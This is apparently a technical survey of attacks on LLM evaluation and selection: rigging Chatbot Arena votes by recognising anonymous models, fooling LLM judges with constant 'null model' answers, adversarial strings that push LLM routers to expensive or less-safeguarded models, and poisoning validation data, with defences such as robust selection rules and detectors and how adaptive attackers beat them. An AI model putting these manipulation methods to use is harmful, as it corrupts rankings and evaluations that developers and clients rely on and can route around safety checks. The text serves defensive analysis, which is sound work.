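$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

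A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 10 points means 51.4%.

The program fits all the ratings together, so a vote between two models can change the position of a third. Suppose A, B and C are hosted models and each pair has received 100 votes. A beats C by 52 to 48, and both A and C beat B by 60 to 40. When every pair has the same number of votes, the ranking follows total wins, so A is first with 112 and C second with 108. If an attacker casts five votes for B over A where honest voters would have picked A, A's total falls to 107 and C ranks first, although the attacker never voted on C.

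In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) trace this weakness to the Borda count, an election method that scores candidates by how many others each voter ranks below them. Earlier work had shown that Bradley–Terry rankings implicitly follow the same rule. Political scientists have documented tactical voting and tactical nominations in Kiribati, which has used the Borda count in some elections.

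### Recognising the anonymous models

To promote a model, an attacker usually has to recognise its answers. Asking the model for its name often works, but Arena discards votes when an answer contains a model's name. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used word counts instead. They collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models and trained a simple classifier to distinguish one target model from the rest. With well-chosen prompts, such as maths problems or questions in Spanish, the classifier's accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. They put the cost of building such a detector at $440.

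Identifying which of many models wrote an answer is harder than recognising the answers of one model. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that named the right one of 25 models about 79% of the time. In a test on real Arena answers, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 from each of three models.

### How many votes move a model

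Both teams simulated their attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million real votes on 129 models. In Huang and colleagues' version, the attacker votes only after detecting the target. An interaction is any prompt the attacker submits, with or without a vote.

| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

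Huang and colleagues conclude that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but two of the one-place moves among their top five took 1,236 and 3,125 votes.

The number of interactions measures the attacker's effort better than the number of votes. With 129 models, the target appears in only about one battle in 65. At the 5% error rate that the researchers assume, the detector would raise several false alarms for each real appearance. The published vote counts seem to leave out these false alarms.

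Min and colleagues avoid waiting for the target model to appear by voting in every battle for whichever result most helps it overtake the model just above it. When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with about 4 when the attacker voted only in the target's own battles. The target still rose 5 or 6 places when it appeared in no new battles. They say in their abstract that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, but the average gain of 10 places took 20,000.

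A smaller, more realistic simulation used 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them. An attacker with the full voting records gained about five places on average, and one with only the public ratings gained about three.

Fleisig and colleagues worked with about 100,000 votes on 55 models and added as many as 10,000 more. Their simplest rule, voting for the target if it appears and otherwise for the worse answer, raised some models by 15 places. Recalculating the ratings before each vote increased the largest gain to 20 places.

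They also found two attacks that don't require dishonest votes:

- In strategic prompting, the attacker asks questions on which the target does well and then votes honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place through prompts in Hungarian.
- In strategic nomination, the attacker enters copies of a model that usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals. Ten copies raised one model from 19th to 4th place, though gains of one to seven places were more typical.

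Used together, they raised one model by 45 places. Strategic prompting can also bias validation data, because an offline test set that reuses the collected prompts will favour models similar to the target.

The number of rigged votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so adding the same 10% would take about 500,000. Smaller rankings, such as those for code or search, are closer in size to the one in the experiments. None of the three teams rigged the live ranking, and Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to do so. (The next section covers how sensitive rankings are to the loss of a few genuine votes.)

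### Making rigged votes expensive or visible

Huang and colleagues worked with Arena on defences and judged them by how much they add to the attacker's costs. For $N$ actions, with at most $m$ per account, the total is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and rate limits force the attacker to open more accounts. A CAPTCHA raises the cost of each action. Rejecting repeated prompts may cost the attacker more, since each new prompt needs its own detector at about $2.20. If every interaction needed a new prompt, moving a model from fifth place to first would cost about $453,000. If the operator checked only the prompts that led to votes, the attacker could reuse a prompt until the target appeared, and the cost would fall to about $6,900 (both totals are calculated).

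An operator can also look for users who vote unusually. A statistical test by Huang and colleagues caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking instead. Publishing slightly wrong ratings exposes attackers who follow the ranking, because they copy its errors. However, adding enough noise to catch them reliably also makes the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

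Min and colleagues also found that attackers could get around their defences. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from an attack in which the attacker mostly abstained, but the attacker can evade this by voting at random instead. The statistical test worked against their own attack until the attacker made about 20% of the votes honest. The detection rate then fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.

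They also tried discarding votes for a model when the existing ratings gave it less than a 30% chance of winning, but the attack still raised its target by about six places. Such a filter also distorts the ratings, because a model with a true 25% chance should win a quarter of its battles, and discarding those wins makes the favourite look better than it is.

These checks do little against strategic prompting and nomination, where each vote may be honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar prompts equal weight, so that many questions in Hungarian can't dominate the ranking. Against nomination, they tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. The largest possible gain fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81.

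### Developers who submit many versions

A developer can improve its position in the ranking without rigging votes by privately testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models are also in the ranking.

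They submitted the same model twice under different names to see how much luck could affect scores. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from testing more versions, but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

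Arena disputed much of this in its reply, saying that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error. By its own analysis, the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive. Arena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions.

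The two sides disagree less about luck than they seem to. Among 27 equally good models, the highest score is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. If the margins of roughly 21 points that Singh and colleagues give are 95% intervals, the winner's score would be about 20 points too high. More votes would shrink this error, as Arena argues, but they wouldn't remove the advantage of a version that voters really prefer. Arena considers that advantage a legitimate improvement, and it is one for a client whose users resemble Arena's voters.

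Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that Arena's first response didn't address developers' freedom to hide their worse scores. Developers can still do this under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which lets them test several versions privately and withdraw them. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release.

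A high rank may also belong to a different model from the one on sale. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted, Arena said Meta should have made clearer that its ranked Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised for human preference. (A later section deals with providers who silently serve another model.)

### Constant answers that win automated comparisons

Human votes are slow to collect, so many developers use a language model as the judge. The judge usually compares a candidate model's answer with a reference model's, and the candidate's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Because the judge reads the candidate's answers, whoever controls the candidate can use them to influence the verdict.

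Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, fooled automated judges with a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every question. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for answer length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These scores matched or beat those of leading models at the time.

The judges in those tests are now old, so a current judge might respond differently to the same text. A later experiment raised a score less conspicuously. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and increased the share that came from Arena from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 questions and no human labels, so the result is weak evidence about Arena's own ranking.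 But the same kind of training could mislead a client who relies on an automated judge, and a filter for suspicious answers wouldn't help because the answers contain no trick.

A client can include a null model among the candidates as a control and reject the judge if it scores well. This would reveal a judge that is easy to fool in general, but not a candidate trained to suit one particular judge. Judges can also favour the first answer or the longer one. Running each comparison in both orders deals with the order bias, and having people grade a sample of the answers can reveal the length bias.

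### Queries that push a router to the expensive model

A router usually chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. A small classifier scores each query, for example by estimating the probability that the strong model would answer it better. If the score reaches a threshold, the router sends the query to the strong model. The operator uses typical queries to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them goes to the strong model.

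*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes short strings of text that raise a router's score for almost any query they are added to. A program searches for such a string by repeatedly changing parts of it to increase the score. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, even with strings developed on a different router, and didn't reduce the quality of the answers. Simply telling the router that a query was complex did not work well.

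The attacker may want to run up the operator's bill or to get the expensive model at a low price. The second motive is probably more common, because any customer who pays a flat price per query can profit from it.

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested existing attacks on four open-source routers, with thresholds that normally sent half the queries to the strong model. Attacks meant to raise costs were the most effective, and against one router, built on a fine-tuned language model, they had a 100% success rate on nearly all the benchmarks. The researchers assume that the attacker in these cases intercepts other users' queries and adds text to them. Such an attacker could do more harm than raising a bill, so a dishonest customer is the more realistic threat.

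The cost of an attack depends on how much the router was saving. Suppose the strong model costs 20 times as much per query as the weak one. If the router normally sends half the queries to the strong model, sending all of them there raises the average cost by a factor of 1.9. If it normally sends 10%, the factor is 6.9. But if only 1% of the queries come from attackers, the total cost in the 10% case rises by about 6%.

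Attackers can also push queries towards the weak model, which may give worse answers or have weaker safeguards. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that people got GPT-5's router to send harmful requests to a less secure model by asking for a quick answer.

A related design, the cascade, tries a small, cheap model first and passes the query to a more expensive one only if the first answer seems inadequate. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) describes an attack that adds about 20 tokens to a query to mislead both the small model and the program that decides whether to pass the query on. The attack makes the cascade both less accurate and more expensive.

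A router attack normally affects one query, and the attacker has to repeat it for the next. Poisoned validation data or a rigged ranking can instead affect which model a client uses for months. A router attack can also affect later queries if the operator regularly resets the threshold using recent traffic. Queries with artificially high scores would then raise the threshold, and the router would send more of honest users' queries to the weak model. Some routers also learn from people's votes on earlier answers, so rigged votes could have a lasting effect on their choices.

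### Defending a router

The first strings that Shafran and colleagues produced looked like gibberish, and a filter could catch them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The researchers then changed the search to favour more natural text, and the new strings passed the filter and still worked. The researchers also discuss monitoring for users whose queries go to the strong model unusually often. This defence is suited to catching a dishonest customer, who needs the attack to work repeatedly, but it may also flag customers who just ask hard questions.

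Zhang and colleagues' defence, RerouteGuard, compares each new query with several known normal ones. A trained detector predicts whether the two queries in each pair belong to the same category, and a majority vote across the pairs decides whether to treat the new query as an attack. Zhang and colleagues report that RerouteGuard detects over 99% of existing attacks, with an average false positive rate below 2.5%. At 2.5%, a service with a million honest queries a day would wrongly flag 25,000 of them. The perplexity filter's failure is also a reason to test any detector against attackers who know how it works.

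An operator can send flagged queries to the weak model instead of blocking them. This would make a cost attack unprofitable and still give wrongly flagged users an answer. But an attacker making a harmful request may want the weak model, so the operator would need to apply the same safety checks to both models.

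## How many poisoned samples change the winner, and which selection rules resist them

When two candidates have similar scores, a few well-chosen validation samples can reverse their order. The number needed depends on the gap between the candidates' scores, the penalty, and how the selection rule combines the scores.

### The margin of safety

Suppose a client ranks candidates by accuracy on 10,000 validation samples. Candidate A gets 9,000 right and candidate C gets 8,800, so A leads by two percentage points. Each added sample that C gets right and A gets wrong reduces A's lead by one answer. After 200 such samples they are tied, and one more puts C ahead.

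An attacker who can choose which samples to replace needs half as many poisoned samples as one who can only add them. Replacing a sample that A got right and C got wrong with one that C gets right and A gets wrong reduces A's lead by two, so 100 replacements turn a 200-sample lead into a tie. An attacker who removes samples at random gains almost nothing from the removals and needs about 196 replacements.

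The same reasoning works for any penalty. Let $n$ be the number of clean samples, $g$ the amount by which A's average loss is lower than C's, and $d$ the amount by which A's loss exceeds C's on each poisoned sample. C overtakes A once the number of added samples, $k$, satisfies

$$k>\frac{n\,g}{d}$$

The difference $d$ between the two models' scores on a poisoned sample can't exceed 1 with accuracy, but it has no upper limit with cross-entropy. If A leads by 0.05 on 10,000 samples and $d$ is 10, about $10{,}000\times 0.05/10=50$ added samples are enough to change the winner, or 0.5% of the data. A $d$ of 10 means that C is almost certain of the sample's label while A gives it a probability of about 0.005%. If $d$ were 20, 25 samples would be enough. A bounded penalty helps because it limits $d$, which guarantees a minimum for $k$, the number of poisoned samples needed.

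These are worst cases, because they require inputs on which A does badly and C does well. In the earlier example of a MOSHI attack, the poisoned samples gave A a loss of 3.0 and C a loss of 2.8. With a difference of 0.2, cancelling A's lead of 0.02 over C would take 1,000 added samples, and B would still win.

Suitable samples are easier to find when the selection rule is accuracy, because the attacker can also change the labels. If A leads C by 200 answers, there must be at least 200 samples that A gets right and C gets wrong. An attacker who relabels 101 of them with C's wrong answers makes C the winner without creating any new inputs. It is harder to know which samples to relabel. A white-box attacker can check the candidates' predictions, but a black-box attacker has to guess from stand-in models. Random mislabelling wouldn't be enough, because neither candidate is more likely to match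 a random label.

A statistically significant lead offers little protection against poisoning. Suppose A alone is right on 400 of the 10,000 samples and C alone on 200. A's lead of 200 is far too large to be due to chance, since its standard deviation is about 24, yet changing 101 labels reverses it. A larger validation set helps against someone who can plant a fixed number of samples, but not against a supplier who controls a fixed share of them, because $k$ then grows in proportion to $n$.

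### What the attacker is allowed to do

Any guarantee about contaminated data depends on what the attacker can change. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe several contamination models. In Huber's model, a share $\epsilon$ of the data comes from a distribution that the attacker chooses without seeing the genuine samples. In the strong contamination model, the attacker inspects the samples and replaces up to a share $\epsilon$ of them with anything.

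The strong model fits MOSHI better because MOSHI's attacker reads the validation set before replacing some of it. The model requires $\epsilon$ to be below one half, since otherwise poisoned samples could outnumber genuine ones. If the entire validation set is poisoned, as in MOSHI's main experiment, no way of combining the scores can help the client.

With clean data, an estimate of an average becomes more precise as the sample grows. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why contamination limits this precision. An attacker can poison two slightly different distributions in different ways so that the resulting mixtures are identical, and then even unlimited data wouldn't show which distribution was the true one.

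If an attacker may have replaced a share $\epsilon$ of the samples, a candidate's clean lead in accuracy can differ from its observed lead by up to $2\epsilon$. If a client thinks that 1% of the samples may be poisoned and sees C ahead by 1.5 points, the client can't tell from the scores which candidate is better.

When losses have no upper limit, the uncertainty depends on how widely they vary. If the client knows only that their standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, the best achievable error is on the order of $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If the loss difference between A and C has a standard deviation of 0.5, 1% contamination could hide a difference of roughly 0.05, which is all of A's lead in the cross-entropy example.

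### Measuring fragility on real data

A client may not know what poison an attacker could make, but can measure how much the choice depends on a few existing samples by finding the smallest number whose removal changes the winner. In 2020, Broderick, Giordano and Meager published a general method for estimating the effect of such removals. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to the Bradley–Terry ratings that Chatbot Arena uses.

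Testing the removal of every combination of votes would take too long, since 57,477 votes contain 1.65 billion pairs. The method gives every vote a weight of 1 and calculates how slightly reducing each weight would change the gap between two models' ratings. It then removes the votes with the largest estimated effect and recalculates all the ratings exactly. This confirms that any reversal it finds is real, but the method can miss some reversals. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

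These are the numbers of removals that changed the top model:

| Ranking | Judge | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
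| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Both votes were losses, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. In a Bradley–Terry model, an unexpected result, such as a loss to a weak model, affects the ratings much more than an expected one.

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. They also found that robustness depends on the gap between scores, and MT-bench compares only six models, so a clearer leader may be part of the explanation. Confidence intervals don't solve the problem, because in some rankings based on them, removing a small share of the votes left the sole leader tied for first.

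The same test is simpler for a validation set, because removing a validation sample doesn't change any candidate. For each sample, the client calculates

$$\delta_i=\ell\big(h_C(x_i),y_i\big)-\ell\big(h_A(x_i),y_i\big)$$

which is positive if the sample favours A. The sum of these values is A's total lead. The client sorts them and removes the largest first until the sum falls below zero. This gives the exact minimum for that pair, with no approximation. Repeating it for every rival and taking the lowest count gives the fragility of the choice. For 180 candidates and 10,000 samples, it needs a table of 1.8 million losses.

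With accuracy, the count is always one more than A's lead in answers, so it is 201 in the first example. With cross-entropy, the count depends on how concentrated the lead is. An average lead of 0.05 adds up to 500. If C was confidently wrong on 60 samples, each with a difference of 9, removing 56 of them would erase the lead.

A low count isn't evidence of tampering. The choice can still be unsafe when the count is high, because a poisoned sample can be more extreme than any genuine one. An attacker who can replace samples needs to replace at most that many, because replacing them with samples that favour neither candidate has the same effect as removing them.

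### Accuracy and clipped losses

The simplest defence is to rank candidates by error rate, which means using the zero-one loss for $\ell$ in the validation loss formula. An attacker who adds fewer than $ng$ samples, or replaces fewer than $ng/2$, cannot overturn a lead of $g$. However, error rate doesn't reflect a model's confidence, which matters if the system uses the model's probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a person.

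A clipped loss, $\min(\ell,c)$, keeps some of that information while limiting each sample's loss to $c$. With cross-entropy and $c=2$, every probability below about 13.5% for the correct label gets the same penalty. A mean-loss lead of 0.05 on 10,000 samples can then withstand almost 250 added samples. Without clipping, about 50 could overturn it if the two models' losses differed by 10 on each.

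However, that assumes clipping leaves the clean lead unchanged, and it may even change the winner. In the example from the first section, a model with 90% accuracy and one very confident mistake had a loss of 0.51, so a less accurate model won with 0.36. Clipping at 2 reduces the first loss to 0.25 and leaves the second at 0.36, so the more accurate model wins. The client should therefore choose $c$ before seeing the results, because someone who chooses it afterwards may be able to decide which model wins.

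Clipping can also leave good and bad candidates with the same score. *Robust Statistics meets elicitability* (Werner, 2024) gives an example in which even the best possible model's numerical predictions are always off by 10 to 20 in either direction on genuine data. If the loss stops rising at an error of 5, a model whose predictions differ from the best model's by up to 5 gets the same score. More generally, squared error is lowest on average when the prediction equals the true mean, but a bounded version of it may be lowest at a different prediction.

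### Trimmed means

A trimmed mean leaves out each candidate's largest losses. With the losses sorted from smallest to largest as $\ell_{(1)}(h),\dots,\ell_{(m)}(h)$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m-t}\sum_{i=1}^{m-t}\ell_{(i)}(h),\qquad t=\lfloor \alpha m\rfloor$$

where $\alpha$ is the share to leave out. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, trimmed means estimate a single average about as well as any method can under contamination, given suitable limits on its spread. Comparing two candidates is harder, because the poison can use up one candidate's allowance and leave the other's free for its genuine mistakes.

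Suppose model A makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 clean samples and model C makes 360, each with a loss of 3. Their losses on the other samples are small and even, and their overall average losses are 0.10 and 0.12. Trimming the largest 5% of each model's losses removes all the mistakes, and A leads with an average of 0.0103 to C's 0.0124. An attacker then adds 220 samples on which A does very badly and C does well. The trim now removes 511 losses from each model. For A, 220 of these come from the poisoned samples, so the trim removes only 291 of its 300 mistakes, but it still removes all of C's. A's average rises to 0.0131, and C wins.

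In this example, poisoning 2.2% of the samples defeats a 5% trim. The plain average would have failed after about 20 poisoned samples, each with a loss difference of 10, so trimming forces the attacker to use about ten times as many. But trimming also reduces A's lead on clean data from 0.02 to 0.002, because it discards the mistakes that account for most of the difference between the candidates.

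One alternative is to remove the same suspicious samples for every candidate. Werner tested a version of this that fits a model to the training data and removes the validation samples with the largest losses under that model. Werner used simulated data with 20 to 500 input variables and set the contaminated entries to 50, far outside the normal range. The share of samples removed always equalled the true contamination rate, which a real client wouldn't know.

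The results were poor despite these advantages. In some settings the method found most of the contaminated samples, in others almost none, and in classification at least one survived in nearly every run. Werner also ranked cross-validation folds by loss and by the difference between ordinary and robust models to find the most contaminated ones. These rankings were often no better than guesses, especially at high contamination. The experiments show how hard it is to clean the data but not how often the wrong model would win, since the errors were in ranking folds and samples rather than candidate models, and a few surviving samples may leave the winner unchanged.

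Trimming did better in another of Werner's simulations, where 5% of the errors came from a distribution that produces occasional extreme values. With a plain average, the true model and a fitted one looked about equally good, but after a 5% trim the true model was clearly ahead. Trimming was still needed with robust training because the comparison used contaminated test data. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2022), Werner's earlier study of choosing a model's input variables, discards whole models instead. It recommends this mainly when contamination is low but not zero.

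The client also has to decide how much to trim. Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* that this makes the problem circular. Ordinary validation is unreliable for choosing settings on contaminated data, but the robust averages that could replace it also need a setting that depends on the unknown share of bad samples.

### The median of block means

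A median withstands extreme values, but the median difference between two candidates on single samples is of little use. Most candidates agree on most samples, so with accuracy the median is zero. Kwon, Lecué and Lerasle (2018), in *A MOM-based ensemble method for robustness, subsampling and hyperparameter tuning*, avoid this by averaging over blocks of samples first. For candidates $h$ and $h'$ and blocks $B_1,\dots,B_V$, they calculate

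$$T(h,h')=\operatorname*{median}_{v=1,\dots,V}\;\frac{1}{|B_v|}\sum_{i\in B_v}\Big[\ell\big(h(x_i),y_i\big)-\ell\big(h'(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]$$

and select the candidate with the smallest value of $\max_{h'}T(h,h')$. In words, they compare each candidate with every rival and pick the one whose least favourable comparison is best.

However extreme its loss, a poisoned sample can corrupt only the block that contains it. As long as more than half the blocks are clean, the median lies within the range of the clean blocks' results. The median may still favour the wrong candidate if the clean blocks disagree.

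Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 samples are poisoned. In the worst case each one spoils a different block, so the client needs more than 2,000 blocks to keep most of them clean, and a typical block has five samples or fewer. If exactly one of A and C is right on 6% of the samples, as in the earlier example, a block of five has a 73% chance of containing no such sample. The median difference in accuracy is then zero, so the rule can't choose between A and C. With cross-entropy the median would rarely be exactly zero, but it would mostly reflect small differences in confidence on easy samples.

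Shuffling the rows before forming the blocks helps a little, because some poisoned samples will then share a block. Blocks of six would leave about 53% of the blocks clean, and blocks of seven about 48%. The rule is more useful against lighter poisoning. With 100 blocks of 100 samples, 49 poisoned samples can't spoil a majority of the blocks, however large their losses are.

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for squared-error regression, under conditions on how widely the data vary. The number of blocks must be at least three times the number of outliers (their term for contaminated samples) and at most an eighth of the sample size, so the guarantee covers at most one outlier per 24 samples, or 416 in a dataset of 10,000. With $V$ blocks and $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidates, it holds with probability at least $1-|\mathcal{H}|^2e^{-V/48}$. Even with three candidates, reaching 99% requires 327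 blocks.

They tested the method on 1,000 simulated samples with 40 blocks, using the LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero. Based on their theory, they expected good results with up to 13 outliers, but the method worked as well as the best available candidate with up to 48. This is encouraging, but only about 24 of the 48 outliers were gross errors, and no attacker had chosen them. The rest were just noisier than usual, and the researchers describe them as possibly informative.

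The computation is manageable because the client has to calculate each candidate's loss on each sample only once, and can reuse those losses to compare all 16,110 pairs of the 180 candidates.

### Voting across separate parts

Another option is to divide the validation set into $V$ disjoint parts and let each part vote for the candidate with the lowest loss on it:

$$\hat{h}=\arg\max_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\mathbf{1}\Big[h=\arg\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}L_v(h')\Big]$$

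Here $L_v(h')$ is the average loss of $h'$ on part $v$, the bracket equals 1 for a vote for $h$ and 0 otherwise, and a tied part casts no vote. Changing one sample can change at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead over a rival by at most two. If A has $a$ votes and its closest rival has $b$, changing fewer than $(a-b)/2$ samples can't change the winner. The client can read this guarantee from the result, and it holds for any penalty.

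It requires each sample to stay in the same part when someone adds other samples. If the client cuts the file into consecutive blocks, one extra row near the top shifts the later rows and may change many votes. Assigning each row to a part by a hash, a number computed from the row's content, avoids this.

In the accuracy example, only A is right on 4% of the samples and only C is right on 2%. Splitting the samples into 100 parts of 100 would give A about 73 votes and C about 15, with 12 ties, and the result would withstand 28 changed samples. It would withstand about 76 with 1,000 parts of ten, and 99 with one sample per part, where the vote just compares accuracy. Larger parts therefore make the result easier to overturn here. With cross-entropy, however, larger parts retain more information about the size of the losses, and the guarantee still limits the effect of extreme losses.

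Similar models also split the vote when there are many candidates. An insider who can edit the search space could add near-copies of A to take votes away from it, without poisoning any data. Comparing candidates two at a time reduces this risk. No published work seems to have tested voting across validation parts as a defence against poisoned model selection.

### Choosing the cheapest of several close candidates

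A client can also ignore small differences in accuracy and select the fastest candidate within, say, two points of the best. Model A is faster than model C and leads it by two points, so an attacker who wants C to win must now put A more than two points behind. On 10,000 samples, this takes just over 200 replacements instead of just over 100.

The rule can lower accuracy by up to two points even without an attack. It also makes some attacks easier. If the attacker wants poor predictions and the fastest candidate is five points behind the best, the attacker only has to bring that candidate within two points, which takes 150 replacements instead of just over 250. The rule therefore better suits a client who worries mainly about running costs.

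### Why cross-validation leaves the poison in place

As Carnerero-Cano and colleagues pointed out, every split in cross-validation contains poisoned samples. If 100 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, each of five random folds contains about 20. Averaging the five results gives every sample the same weight as before, so the margin formula still applies, apart from any effect the poison has on training.

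Trimming within each fold can still fail. Werner points out that a single fold can distort the average over all the folds if its share of contaminated samples is larger than the share the client trims. Taking the median over five folds doesn't help either if all five contain poisoned samples.

*Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (Lecué and Lerasle, 2017) proposes a version of cross-validation that takes the median of block means within each fold, then the median across folds. They note that the number of blocks must be at least twice the number of outliers, so heavy poisoning leads to very small blocks.

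### What nobody has tried against MOSHI

Nobody appears to have tested any of these rules against MOSHI, since Petrucci et al. and Pajola et al. used only the plain average loss. A first test would take little work, because researchers could reuse the published code to recreate the candidates and poisoned samples and change only how the victim combines the losses.

The rules might do well in such a test, since MOSHI's objective doesn't directly favour the model that the attacker wants. But the test would need to include an attacker who knows the rule and trains the generator against it, for example by using the clipped loss in the hijack cost. When candidates are close, these rules aren't guaranteed to withstand even 10% poisoning, which was sometimes enough in the MOSHI experiments. An attacker who replaces 10% of the samples with perfectly chosen ones can erase an accuracy lead of almost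 20 points.

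## Checking validation data before it is used

Petrucci and colleagues discuss only one countermeasure to MOSHI, which is to detect the poisoned samples before the selection stage uses them. They suggest a detector like the one in Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017), which screens the inputs of a finished classifier. They didn't test one, and they expect better-disguised samples would get past it.

### Detectors that try to rebuild each sample

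MagNet compresses and rebuilds each sample with an autoencoder. The defender trains it only on normal samples, so it should rebuild similar samples well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector measures the reconstruction error

$$E(x)=\lVert x-ae(x)\rVert_p$$

where $ae(x)$ is the rebuilt sample, and rejects $x$ if the error is above a threshold. A second detector runs the classifier on both the original and the rebuilt version and rejects the sample if the two predictions differ too much. Neither needs examples of an attack.

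An autoencoder might detect MOSHI's poisoned validation samples because they look almost nothing like the originals. A client can train the autoencoder on the training data, which MOSHI leaves clean.

Meng and Chen set their detector's threshold on normal validation samples, so that it rejects only a small share of them. If a client did this with the suspect validation set, the detector would reject the same small share however many samples were poisoned. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 samples are poisoned and the client sets the threshold to reject 0.1%, the detector will flag ten samples and miss at least 990 poisoned ones. The client should set the threshold on held-out training data instead.

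One of the autoencoders Meng and Chen used for handwritten digits never shrinks the image, so it may copy strange images fairly well. An autoencoder that compresses the image more would probably be a better detector here.

### What happened when attackers adapted

In Meng and Chen's own tests on digits, MagNet kept accuracy above 99% against nine of ten attacks by someone who didn't know its parameters, but it did much worse against attackers who knew them. So Meng and Chen proposed training many different autoencoders and picking one at random, which raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 80%.

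This defence soon failed. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that would fool all of them, penalising any image that their copies of the detector would reject. The resulting images fooled the real MagNet 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. The changes to the images had to be 37% and 50% larger, respectively, than without the defence, but they were still small.

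Some attackers did well against MagNet without knowing it was in use. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) cites evidence that MagNet was less effective against attacks that limit the sum of the pixel changes instead of the sum of their squares.

A MOSHI attacker could copy Carlini and Wagner's method. The attacker can read the training data, so they can train similar detectors and add the same penalty to the generator's objective. The task is harder because each sample has to fool A more than C, but easier because the sample doesn't have to stay close to any particular original.

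Other detectors have a similar record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts one study that evaded ten detection methods and another that broke all thirteen defences it examined. *Learning to Verify* (2026) warns that a detector can look effective until attackers include its score in their objective, and recommends attacking each detector directly before trusting it. Until someone tests detectors for validation data this way, they are best seen as an easy way to filter out careless attacks.

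### Comparing the validation set with the training set

A client who receives separate training and validation files can compare them before training a model. These comparisons are standard data checks, but no one appears to have tested them against MOSHI.

Duplicates are the easiest to find. An attacker who has one effective sample may plant it many times. Rows that appear in both the training and validation sets are also a concern, because they give an advantage to candidates that memorise their training data. An attacker could favour a large model without fabricating any data, by copying training rows into the validation set.

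Label counts can expose clumsy tampering. If ten classes are equally common, each should have about 1,000 of 10,000 validation samples, with a standard deviation of 30. A class with 1,200 samples would therefore be suspicious. MOSHI could pass this check because its generator produces samples for any label the attacker requests.

A more sensitive check is to train a classifier to tell the two files apart. The client mixes equal numbers of training and validation samples, trains the classifier on half of the mixture to predict which file each came from, and tests it on the rest. It should see the labels as well as the inputs, since an attacker may have changed only the labels. If the files come from the same source, its accuracy should be about 50%. If a share $\epsilon$ of the validation set is poisoned and perfectly recognisable, the best possible accuracy is

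$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

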